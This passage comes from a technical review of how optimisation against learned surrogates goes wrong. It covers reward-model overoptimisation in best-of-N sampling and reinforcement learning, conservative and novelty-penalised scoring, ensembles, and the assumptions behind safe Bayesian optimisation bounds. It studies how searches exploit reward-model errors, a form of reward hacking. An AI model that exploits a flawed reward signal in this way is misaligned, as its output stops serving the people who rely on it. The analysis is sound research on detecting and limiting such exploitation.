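α controls the initial gain and β the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, although the surrogate's score keeps rising. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true rewards and a smaller decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

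Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extrapolation error, since a normally distributed reward would keep rising if the only error were independent normal noise. They suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model will keep scoring longer ones higher even after extra length stops helping.

On this account, fresh data should reduce the decline. Suppose developers divide the training into k equal stages and collect new comparisons for each. If α and β stay the same and the stages' distances add up to d, the final reward is βd·log k higher than with a single stage. The α term, which Gao and colleagues connect with selection error, does not change. This result is calculated from the fitted curve, and they did not test it.

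A falling curve does not prove that the search has reached unfamiliar inputs, however. In best-of-N, every answer comes from the same language model however large N is. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions whose answers are either right or wrong. The method succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score are normal, accuracy follows one of four courses as N grows:

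| | Correct answers' scores vary more | Wrong answers' scores vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher on average | Rises towards 100% | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answers score higher on average | Falls, then rises towards 100% | Falls towards zero |

In small samples the averages matter most, and in large ones the spread does. As with the largest of K errors, the highest of N normal scores with mean μ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N). Setting this equal for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers gives the approximate point at which wrong answers catch up:

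N* = exp[(μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²].

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for correct answers is 0.8, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about 270,000 samples. At 0.7 this takes about 260 samples, and at 0.5 about seven. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether anyone draws enough samples to see the decline.

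Yano and colleagues used six reward models near the top of a public ranking to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some cases accuracy rose and then fell as more answers were sampled. They also tried a stopping rule that needs no correct answers. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the higher one as the correct answers, and stops sampling once it has passed the estimated N*. With a reward model that was especially prone to this fall in accuracy, the rule improved accuracy on the affected problems and used fewer samples. It would fail if the wrong answers formed the higher group.

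Selection alone can produce a rise and fall if the surrogate's errors are larger for bad options than for good ones. Gao and colleagues' argument rules out only noise with the same spread everywhere. Their reinforcement learning results fit extrapolation more naturally, because training changes which answers the language model produces.

How far a search can usefully go also depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a reward model trained on M comparisons. These involve at most 2M different answers, of which a fraction p is relevant to any one prompt. In their model, a comparison carries no information about answers outside it. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the argument that bounded the largest of K errors also bounds the improvement:

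gain ≤ σ√(2·min{D, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where D is now the KL divergence. Pushing the divergence well beyond log(pM) cannot add to the guaranteed ceiling, and extra data raises that ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a judge of 70 billion parameters and surrogates of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law fitted the results closely, with R² between 97 and 99 per cent.

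### Lowering the score where the search goes

Trabucco and colleagues' conservative objective models (COMs) change the surrogate before the final search begins. During training, the method runs gradient ascent from the measured designs to find inputs that the current surrogate may overrate. It then adjusts the surrogate to minimise

½·E_data[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α·(E_found[f̂(x)] − E_data[f̂(x)]),

where y is a measured score and each E is an average. The first term fits the measurements. The second lowers predictions for the designs that gradient ascent found and raises them for the measured designs, which keeps the surrogate from underestimating everything. The weight α adjusts itself so that the average prediction for the found designs exceeds the average for the measured ones by no more than a fixed amount. Training and the final search both use 50 steps, so the search stays within the region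 where training has lowered the scores.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the surrogate's average prediction for the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true function and the network change at limited rates, and it uses an idealised account of how networks learn. The guarantee covers only the average. If the surrogate underestimates nine designs by 1 and overestimates the tenth by 5, the average prediction is too low, but a search for the highest score may well choose the tenth.

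In the original tests, COMs was best or within one standard deviation of the best on four of seven tasks. Its average normalised score was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next-best method. Its designs also stayed good when the search ran for more steps, and were more stable than those from plain gradient ascent.

Later comparisons are less favourable. The scores below come from *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes its own method, SPADE. Each is the best score among 128 proposals, averaged over eight runs.

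| Method | Robot body | Language-model data mixture | DNA binding | Mean rank of 24, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the data | 0.565 | 1.000 | 0.439 | – |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.293 | 0.998 | 0.923 | 14.0 |
| COMs | 0.878 | 0.815 | 0.937 | 15.3 |
| RoMA | 0.592 | 0.968 | 0.662 | 16.2 |
| SPADE | 0.978 | 1.019 | 0.923 | 2.8 |

COMs prevents the collapse on the robot task, but does much worse than plain gradient ascent at choosing the proportions of five kinds of training text. That problem has only five dimensions, and plain gradient ascent caused no damage there, so the conservatism seems only to have lowered performance. On Qian and colleagues' five tasks, which do not include the text mixture, COMs ranked slightly ahead of plain gradient ascent (10.3 against 12.0 out of 25).

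Later methods changed different parts of the procedure. Instead of pushing scores down, RoMA smooths the surrogate around each candidate before the next step, so that a small change in the design can't produce a large jump in the score. LTR trains the surrogate to put designs in the right order instead of predicting their exact scores, and came second in Qian and colleagues' comparison. SPADE discourages predictions far above the average of a design's ten nearest measured neighbours, and sets a minimum uncertainty that rises with distance from the data. Its search maximises the prediction minus the uncertainty. Without the distance rules, its scores fell on all six tasks, though usually by only a few hundredths.

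All these tests measure performance. If the same training were applied to a model of a safety margin, it would lower ĝ at the unfamiliar options that the search finds, which would shrink the predicted safe set. This would remove some options that were wrongly predicted to be safe, along with some that are safe.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, leave the reward model as it is and subtract a penalty from its score. They reverse a technique that encourages exploration in reinforcement learning. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network on familiar inputs. It tends to predict badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as a measure of novelty. "Curiosity" methods reward this error, while "caution" penalises it:

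cautious score = r̂(x) − λ‖P(x) − T(x)‖².

Here r̂ is the reward model's score for answer x, T(x) is a set of features from inside the reward model, P(x) is the small network's prediction of them, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The small network trains on ordinary answers from the language model and needs no labels. An earlier approach limits how far the whole distribution of chosen answers may move. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike.

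They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter language model and the OASST reward model. They trained the small network only on answers to training questions from GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy when the method selects from 512 answers, with the best accuracy at any N in brackets.

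| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 80.3% (81.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 22.1% (22.9%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. But the penalty alone did nearly as well as the combination, so the reward model contributed less than one percentage point. On the other two sets, using the reward model's score lowered accuracy. Adding it to the penalty halved accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, which means its highest scores there tended to go to wrong answers. Yu and colleagues explain that on problems much harder than those it was trained on, the reward model responds to superficial signs of quality. A penalty for novelty cannot make such a score informative, and accuracy on these two sets was highest without it.

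In one of their examples, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the question asks for the difference between David's and Raymond's amounts. A long step-by-step answer halves David's amount instead of Sarah's to find Raymond's, so it gives 50 pounds instead of 100. It also leaves out the required marker before the final number. The reward model ranked this answer first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. The penalty may have responded more to the missing marker than to the reasoning mistake, so part of the improvement on GSM8K could come from checking the format.

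The small network also has to be imperfect, because if it predicts well even on strange answers, its errors no longer distinguish them from ordinary ones. Versions with a fuller architecture predicted the reward model's features about twice as accurately as simpler versions, but gave final accuracies of 78 to 80 per cent, compared with 81 to 82 per cent for the simpler ones. The choice of features also affected the results. When the small network learned to predict the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, final accuracy never exceeded 75 per cent.

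### Unfamiliar is not the same as unreliable

COMs and caution both assume that the surrogate is less trustworthy on unfamiliar options, but the delivery robot shows that a surrogate can be right far from its data and wrong within it. If the engineer had fitted a curve with an x² term to the same measurements, it would have given the correct limit of 2 metres per second, although no test came near that speed. A rule that rejected speeds outside the data would keep the robot at half its safe speed. If the floor is wet and the brakes have a tenth of their usual effect, the robot needs 2 metres to stop from 0.9 metres per second, which is well within the tested range. A novelty check based only on speed would find nothing unusual.

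The benchmarks contain cases of both kinds. The DNA task is to find an eight-letter sequence that binds strongly to a protein. The training data cover about half of the 65,536 possible sequences, and the best training sequence scores 0.439. Plain gradient ascent found sequences that scored above 0.9 in both Yang's and Qian's comparisons, so the surrogate's predictions were useful for finding good sequences absent from the data. Many of these probably differ from some measured sequence by only a letter or two, so a check based on distance might accept them, but a check that rejects high predicted scores would not.

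Caution provides the opposite case, in which an answer looks familiar but is wrong. With the penalty alone, the method picks the most familiar-looking of 512 answers. That answer was wrong 20 per cent of the time on GSM8K, where the small network had trained on the same kind of question, and 88 per cent of the time on MATH-500. With the reward model's score added, the error rates were 19 and 90 per cent. A wrong answer can follow the usual format and use ordinary steps. Similarly, a learned world model, which predicts what a robot will see next, can produce an ordinary-looking safe scene for a dangerous action.

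## Pessimistic bounds in safe Bayesian optimisation

The obvious precaution against an overestimated safety margin is to require the estimate to exceed zero by some amount. In the running example, the 100 attractive options all have g = −1, and the chance that at least one is accepted under the rule ĝ ≥ 0 is 90 per cent. Requiring ĝ ≥ 1, two standard deviations above the limit, reduces that chance to 0.3 per cent. Under the stricter rule, the chance rises to 27 per cent with 10,000 such options and to 96 per cent with 100,000.

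The extra margin gives less protection against options that are only just unsafe. If g is barely below zero, an error of two standard deviations is enough for an option to pass, and at least one of 100 such options passes 90 per cent of the time.

So a margin that works for a small search is too small for a large one. To keep the chance of accepting an unsafe option at 1 per cent when every option is barely unsafe, the margin must be 3.7 standard deviations for 100 options, 4.8 for 10,000 and 5.6 for a million. These increases are modest, but the calculation assumes independent normal errors of a known size. A real surrogate has larger errors in some places than in others, its errors at neighbouring options are similar, and a continuous setting such as a speed offers infinitely many options. Safe Bayesian optimisation therefore computes a separate uncertainty for each option and subtracts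 a multiple of it, set by a theorem, from the predicted safety.

### Gaussian process regression

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the true margins at any collection of options as jointly normal. A function k(x, x′), called the kernel, gives the covariance between the margins at two options. It is high for similar options and falls as they move apart, at a rate set by a number called the length scale. After some measurements y with noise variance λ, the estimate and its variance at option x are

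μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x),

where k(x) lists the covariances between x and the measured options, and K holds the covariances among the measured options themselves. The estimate μ(x) serves as ĝ(x), and the pessimistic bound is μ(x) − βσ(x) for some multiple β.

Suppose that margins have a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, and that one almost noise-free measurement gives a margin of 2. At an option whose correlation with the measured one is c, the estimate is 2c and the uncertainty is √(1 − c²). With β = 2 and the common squared exponential kernel, the bound stays above zero up to 0.83 length scales from the measurement. With β = 10, it stays above zero only up to 0.20 length scales, so the search must take much shorter steps. If the engineer sets the length scale four times too long, both distances are also four times too long.

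The formula for σ does not contain the measured values y, so a surprising measurement changes the estimate but not σ, unless somebody also changes the kernel. If the kernel describes the true function poorly, σ can be far too small.

### SafeOpt step by step

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 for problems in which safety meant a minimum level of performance, so that g was simply f minus that minimum. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to constraints that are separate from the objective. They had robots in mind, where an aggressive controller may track its target closely on average and still overshoot dangerously. The algorithm runs as follows:

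1. The engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe, such as a sluggish but stable controller.
2. Gaussian processes fitted to the measurements give an interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for both f and g at every setting. The lower end of the interval for g is the pessimistic bound ℓ(x).
3. The predicted safe set grows. If x already belongs to it and the slope of g never exceeds L, then every x′ with ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 joins, where d is the distance between the two settings.
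4. Within this set, the algorithm finds the settings that could still be the best, because the upper end of their interval for f is at least as high as the highest lower end.
5. It also finds the settings that could enlarge the set. These are the ones where a margin as high as the upper end of the interval for g would admit at least one new setting.
6. The next trial is the setting with the widest interval among these two groups. The result updates the model, and the process repeats from step 2.

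At the end, the algorithm recommends the safe setting with the highest lower bound on f. Berkenkamp and colleagues also describe a simpler version without L, which accepts every setting with μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0.

SafeOpt chooses trials by their uncertainty instead of their estimated performance, so it does not favour settings whose performance the surrogate overestimates. But early in a run, the most uncertain settings usually lie on the boundary of the predicted safe set, where a small error is most likely to make a trial unsafe.

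### The safety guarantee

Suppose the interval for g contains the true value at every setting and before every trial. Any setting x′ that joins the predicted safe set through x then satisfies

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

A pessimistic bound can prevent selection error if it never overestimates the safety of any setting. The search then has no overestimates to exploit, and every setting the algorithm accepts is safe, however it chooses among them.

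The bound has to hold at all settings simultaneously. If it held with 99 per cent probability at each setting separately, the search might still go to a setting where it fails. The bound also has to hold throughout the run, because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of trials. If each of 30 trials has an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 26 per cent.

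Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that with a suitable β, the probability that every trial in a run is safe is at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. After enough trials, the recommended setting also performs within a chosen tolerance of the best that the search can reach through safe steps. SafeOpt will not find a better safe region on the far side of an unsafe gap.

The most widely used formula for β, which Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017, is

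β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

R describes the size of the measurement noise. γ is the most information the measurements so far could have given about the function, and it usually grows more slowly than the number of measurements. B is an upper limit on the complexity of the true function.

The formula contains a limit on the function's complexity instead of the number of options. A function that cannot change abruptly has related errors at neighbouring settings, so dividing a range more finely adds few new chances for error. However, β can still be large. If B = 10, β is more than 10, well above the 5.6 standard deviations that sufficed for a million independent options. This is because the theorem does not assume that the true function is a typical draw from the Gaussian process. It covers every function whose complexity is at most B, including one an adversary has picked, so σ is no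 longer a standard deviation in the ordinary sense.

### The limit on complexity

Complexity here means the function's norm in the space of functions that the kernel generates (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). These functions are sums of kernel-shaped bumps, or limits of such sums. If g(x) = Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, x), its squared norm is

‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

With a kernel of height 1, a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Two bumps far apart, with heights 3 and 4, have a norm of 5, and a hundred separate bumps of height 1 have a norm of 10. Narrow features raise the norm much more. Under the squared exponential kernel, a bump less than about 0.7 times as wide as the kernel has an infinite norm, so no value of B is large enough.

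Very few engineers could say what B should be for a real machine. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the known ways of expressing the norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. These help with intuition, but the researchers found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. Three of them, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently derive a reliable upper bound on the norm from established engineering knowledge.

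Measurements can't confirm that B is large enough either. They can show that the function's norm is at least a certain size, but a narrow dip between two measured settings would raise the norm without changing any result so far. Choosing a very large B as a precaution makes the bound too pessimistic for the search to move to new settings.

### What a wrong B does

The Aachen team measured both problems in simulation. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10, and set a safety threshold for each so that part of its range was unsafe. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every function. Each run had 20 trials and began in the safe stretch that contained the function's maximum. All the algorithms received a slope limit about 10 per cent above the true one.

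One version of SafeOpt used β = 2, a popular rule of thumb. Three others computed β from a rigorous formula with δ = 0.01, one with a B that was too low, one with the correct B and one with a B that was too high. The last row of the table shows the team's own method, which does not use B. A violation is a run with at least one unsafe trial. Safety in these tests meant a minimum level of performance, so final performance is the safety margin of the recommended setting as a share of the largest margin available.

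| Method | Violations, average | Violations, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With the correct B, SafeOpt had no violations in a million runs, but almost a third of the runs never started. Doubling B as a precaution raised this to more than two thirds. Runs fail to start because the algorithm is still uncertain about a setting after measuring it. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the uncertainty after one measurement is about 0.1. If B = 20, the lower bound at that setting is at least 2 below the estimate, so one measurement justifies a move only if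 the start has a margin of more than about 2.

In the row for B = 2.5, 0.86 per cent of runs over all 100 functions had a violation, which is within the promised 1 per cent, but on the worst function 13.38 per cent did. The average can mislead an engineer, who tunes one machine with one true function and cannot know whether that function resembles the average case or the worst.

In a separate test, the interval with β = 2 missed the true function somewhere in its range for 27 per cent of datasets on average. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, so the interval must have failed most of the time on some functions and hardly ever on others. A miss does not necessarily lead to an unsafe trial, because it may occur at a setting that the search never tries.

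A correct B does not guarantee safety if the kernel is wrong. In a test with the model's length scale set four times too long, SafeOpt violated the safety constraint even with the rigorous formula.

### Current practice

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* found no earlier implementation of SafeOpt that used a β the theory supports. A recent review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reports that most applications still fix β at 2 or 3. Other methods adjust β during the run according to the failures they observe, which is a form of the held-out checking discussed later. The review covers 110 studies in which researchers tuned controllers on real hardware. Only 16 used safe exploration, and 57 used Bayesian optimisation without any extension.

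Berkenkamp and colleagues, who proved the theorem for separate constraints, used β = 2 in their experiments. In the first, they tuned the position controller of a small quadrotor drone that had to move one metre sideways. The range of settings deliberately included some certain to crash it. In 30 flights the algorithm tried no unsafe setting and found a faster, smoother controller. In a second experiment, with a different controller, SafeOpt again kept to safe settings, whereas the same search without the safety constraint explored further and eventually tried an unsafe one.

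These flights do not show that two standard deviations are enough. In the second experiment, the team chose short length scales to encourage caution, and their assumptions proved conservative for the real drone. A short length scale makes σ rise quickly away from the data, which can compensate for a small β. The team also acknowledges that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole run.

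According to the review, short length scales are now common, and many researchers fix them before the experiment starts instead of fitting them to the data as it comes in. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided fitting them because the algorithm chooses its own data, and a length scale fitted to that data may give intervals that don't contain the true function. But a fixed value can be wrong too. The review cites a study of an autonomous racing car in which misspecified Gaussian process settings led to safety violations.

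The Aachen team suggest that SafeOpt with a constant β should be called cautious rather than safe. A cautious method may be good enough for a drone that can survive an occasional crash, where users can also choose β by trial and error. They can't do that where even one failure is unacceptable.

### Safety from a limit on the slope

The remedy in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* is to stop relying on the Gaussian process for safety. The user of Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO) supplies two numbers: L, a limit on how steeply the true margin can change, and E, a limit on the size of the measurement noise. If a trial at setting z returned a measured margin y, then a new setting x joins the predicted safe set when

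y − E − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0.

The proof that x is safe takes one line:

g(x) ≥ g(z) − L·d(z, x) ≥ y − E − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0.

The first step holds because the margin cannot fall faster than L, and the second because the measurement cannot exceed the true margin by more than E. The third is the condition for joining. The settings supplied at the start are safe by assumption. So if L and E are right, every trial is certain to be safe, with no failure probability δ.

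The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad model can now only waste trials. This explains why LoSBO performed best in the table. It explored with β = 2, which is too optimistic for functions of norm 10, but this could not affect safety.

The delivery robot from the previous section has a true margin of g(x) = 1 − x²/4, whose slope is never steeper than 1.5 at speeds up to 3 metres per second. With L = 1.5 and perfect measurements, a search that starts at 1 metre per second and always takes the longest permitted step goes to 1.5, then 1.79, then 1.92, and approaches the true limit of 2 without passing it. Using the straight line fitted to low-speed tests led to a recommended speed of 4.2 metres per second.

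Now suppose the engineer estimates L from the same low-speed tests. Between 0 and 1 metre per second, the slope is never steeper than 0.5. With L = 0.5, the first step goes to 2.5 metres per second, where the robot needs 1.56 metres to stop but has only 1 metre. The margin falls more steeply at higher, untested speeds, so estimating the slope from safe data repeats the extrapolation error that the limit was meant to prevent.

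### Is the slope easier to know?

Engineers can at least interpret a bound on the slope, because it is the most that the outcome can change per unit change in a setting. Sometimes they can derive it from physics. Anyone who knows that stopping distance grows with the square of speed can work out L for the robot. Fiedler and colleagues suggest getting the bound from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and say that practitioners have to judge each case for themselves.

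*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, however, says that finding L, an upper limit on the slope, is "not trivial" in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L from their working version of SafeOpt because a wrong value causes either excessive caution or unsafe trials, and they found a kernel more intuitive to specify. Without L, the user has one less number to guess, but safety depends entirely on the Gaussian process.

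The simulations can't be used to answer this question, because the Aachen team calculated L from the true functions. They show how well LoSBO works when the slope is known. The comparison with SafeOpt was fair, because SafeOpt was also given privileged information (B = 10), but a real user would have neither number.

Even a correct L has to cover the steepest part of the range, so one sharp drop shortens the permitted steps everywhere. Performance may fall so abruptly near the point where a controller becomes unstable that no useful L exists. The noise limit E raises a similar problem. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so the user has to argue that the sensor cannot be wrong by more than E.

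LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting. The proof of that guarantee relies on using the Gaussian process to determine which settings are safe, so it doesn't apply to LoSBO, which determines safety separately. The team suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, though they met none in their experiments. If that happens, the user can change β freely, which would be dangerous in SafeOpt.

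Both algorithms search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three tuning parameters. For larger problems, the team propose a variant that keeps LoSBO's safety rule but searches the safe set without a grid. On one-dimensional functions, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with the rigorous formula.

### Estimating the norm from data

If nobody can know B in advance, it might be possible to estimate it from the measurements. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, propose an algorithm that estimates the norm during the run and passes the estimate to SafeOpt. The obvious estimate, the norm of the surrogate's prediction μ, would make the bound too optimistic because it approaches the true norm from below as data accumulates.

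PACSBO therefore uses a small neural network, trained on artificial functions whose norms are known. The network predicts the final value of the norm of μ from how the norm has changed as the measurements became denser. To check the prediction, the program generates many random functions that pass through the measurements, apart from simulated noise, and calculates their norms. It accepts the network's B if B is at least their average norm plus an allowance for sampling error. Otherwise, it generates more random functions and eventually multiplies B by a safety factor.

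The allowance comes from a standard inequality and shrinks as the number of random functions grows. Tokmak and colleagues use it to prove that an accepted B is at least the true norm with probability 1 − δ. But the proof assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of all the random functions the program could generate. That average depends on the limit the user sets on the size of the functions' coefficients. If the limit is too low, the random functions will be too simple, and generating more of them will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

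The method adapts to data. In three toy examples with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable B was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. In a simulation with a true norm of 2, PACSBO explored faster than SafeOpt with B = 10. In another simulation, SafeOpt with B = 0.4 ran unsafe trials. PACSBO began with a similarly mistaken assumption but raised its estimate and stayed safe.

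The last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the limit on the coefficients was so low in that simulation that the check could pass far too easily, and the theorem then guarantees very little. The neural network's prediction kept the search safe, and the network had been trained on artificial functions of much the same kind. PACSBO also tuned a real rotary pendulum, an arm that has to balance a rod upright, without a failure in 15 trials. Tokmak and colleagues do not prove that the whole procedure is safe, and leave this to future work.

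PACSBO is also faster partly because it estimates separate norms for the region around its measurements and for the whole range, so a rough patch far away does not slow the search where the function is smooth. Estimating a slope limit locally would also help, because a single limit for the whole range is too strict in smooth regions.

### Bounds from sampled functions

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use the norm. The user describes the unknown function as a sum of fixed building blocks with random coefficients, and chooses the blocks and the distribution of the coefficients. The program draws many such functions and adjusts each one to match the measurements, apart from simulated noise. The pessimistic bound at each setting is the lowest value among these adjusted functions. The blocks can include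 sudden jumps, which a slope limit rules out and which are hard to represent with an ordinary kernel.

The guarantee assumes that the true function is interchangeable with the sampled functions. In an example with 1,000 settings, the bounds had to contain the whole true function with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This required 674 sampled functions, only 28 of which touched the upper or lower bound at any setting. Under the assumption, the true function is no more likely than any sample to be one that forms the bounds, so the probability that it falls outside them is roughly 28 in 675, or 4 per cent. The full calculation allows for chance variation in the sampling and gives the 90 per cent probability with 99.9 per cent confidence. An older rule that does not count the functions touching the bounds would have required 21,338 samples.

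The method replaces B with the assumption that, given the measurements, the true function follows the same distribution as the adjusted samples. This is a strong assumption. The adjustment is convenient to compute but does not in general produce the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. Even a user who starts with a correct description of the function may therefore sample from the wrong distribution. The researchers leave the effect of such errors to future work.

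The probability is also an average over the functions that the user's description allows, whereas SafeOpt's theorem holds for every function within its norm limit. A method that guarantees only an average could behave like SafeOpt with B = 2.5, whose failure rate was within 1 per cent on average over 100 functions but was 13 per cent on one of them.

The guarantee applies to each trial separately. The team used the method to tune two settings of a rotary pendulum over 20 trials, allowing a 10 per cent chance of failure in each, and had no violations. If the failures were independent, up to 88 per cent of such runs could include at least one failure without breaking the guarantee. To keep the total chance of failure to 1 per cent, the user would have to allow only 0.05 per cent per trial, which requires many more sampled functions and gives wider bounds.

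## What ensembles of models catch and what they miss

The bounds in the previous section require a limit on the true function's complexity or slope, or a description of the functions it could be. Nobody can supply these for something like the quality of a written answer. Engineers usually model such quantities by training several neural networks to predict the same thing and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

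### Training the members and combining their estimates

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons between answers. All five started from the same pretrained language model, but each had a different random initialisation of its final layer and a different ordering of the data. Other researchers train each member on a different part or random resample of the data, or pretrain each network separately, which takes far more compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less compute, in which the members share one large network and only the small final layers are separate.

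The members of an ensemble fit the training data about equally well, so they should agree on options similar to those in the data. They can disagree on unfamiliar options, where the data are consistent with several answers.

Suppose J members estimate the margin of the same option. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine such estimates:

- Mean: the average of the J estimates.
- Minimum: the lowest of the J estimates.
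- Penalised mean: the average minus c times the variance of the estimates. Some versions use the standard deviation instead.

The mean works if the members' errors cancel. It gives little protection against one very bad member, since if one of five overestimates a margin by 10, the mean rises by 2. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate, but one member that underestimates can exclude a good option. The penalised mean relies on the members disagreeing more where their errors are larger.

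The members' scores also have to be on the same scale. Training on comparisons constrains only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so two reward models can agree on every comparison and still give scores 10 points apart. The minimum would then always come from the same member. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by training each member to keep the average of the two scores in every pair near zero. A margin in physical units, such as metres of stopping distance, does not have this problem.

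### How correlation limits averaging

Let each member's error have standard deviation σ, and let any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

variance of the mean = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the J members of an ensemble have equal variance and a positive pairwise correlation ρ, their mean has the same variance as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. This effective number of members never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an infinite ensemble reduces variance only as much as averaging two independent models.

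In the running example, 100 attractive options all have g = −1, and each surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The search accepts an option if its estimated margin is zero or more. The table shows what happens when the search uses the mean of an ensemble.

| Ensemble | Effective number | Standard deviation of the mean's error | At least one of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 0.50 | 90% |
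| Five, ρ = 0 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.04% |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.39 | 39% |
| Infinitely many, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 0.35 | 21% |

Five independent models almost eliminate the risk, but five correlated models reduce it by only somewhat more than half. Even with infinitely many correlated models, searching over about a thousand attractive options brings the risk back to 90 per cent.

When the members' errors are normal and equally large, a mean with a fixed safety margin beats the minimum. With five members and ρ = 0.5, using the minimum lowers the chance that at least one unsafe option passes to about 3 per cent, but it also rejects 8 per cent of safe options with g = +1, whereas the mean without a margin rejects 0.5 per cent. Requiring the mean to be at least 0.47 also rejects 8 per cent of these safe options, but it lowers the risk to 0.8 per cent. The minimum is more useful when single members occasionally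 make huge errors.

The penalised mean has no advantage here either. Every option in the example has the same error distribution, so the spread of the estimates does not indicate which options the ensemble overestimates. Subtracting the spread only adds a somewhat random safety margin.

### Deriving the penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They give each answer a distribution p of possible scores r instead of a single score. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, at a price of κ for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

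pessimistic score = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + κ·KL(Q‖p)}.

Let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/κ), which gives low scores extra weight. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence shows that, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + κ·KL(Q‖p) = κ·KL(Q‖Q*) − κ·log E_p[exp(−r/κ)].

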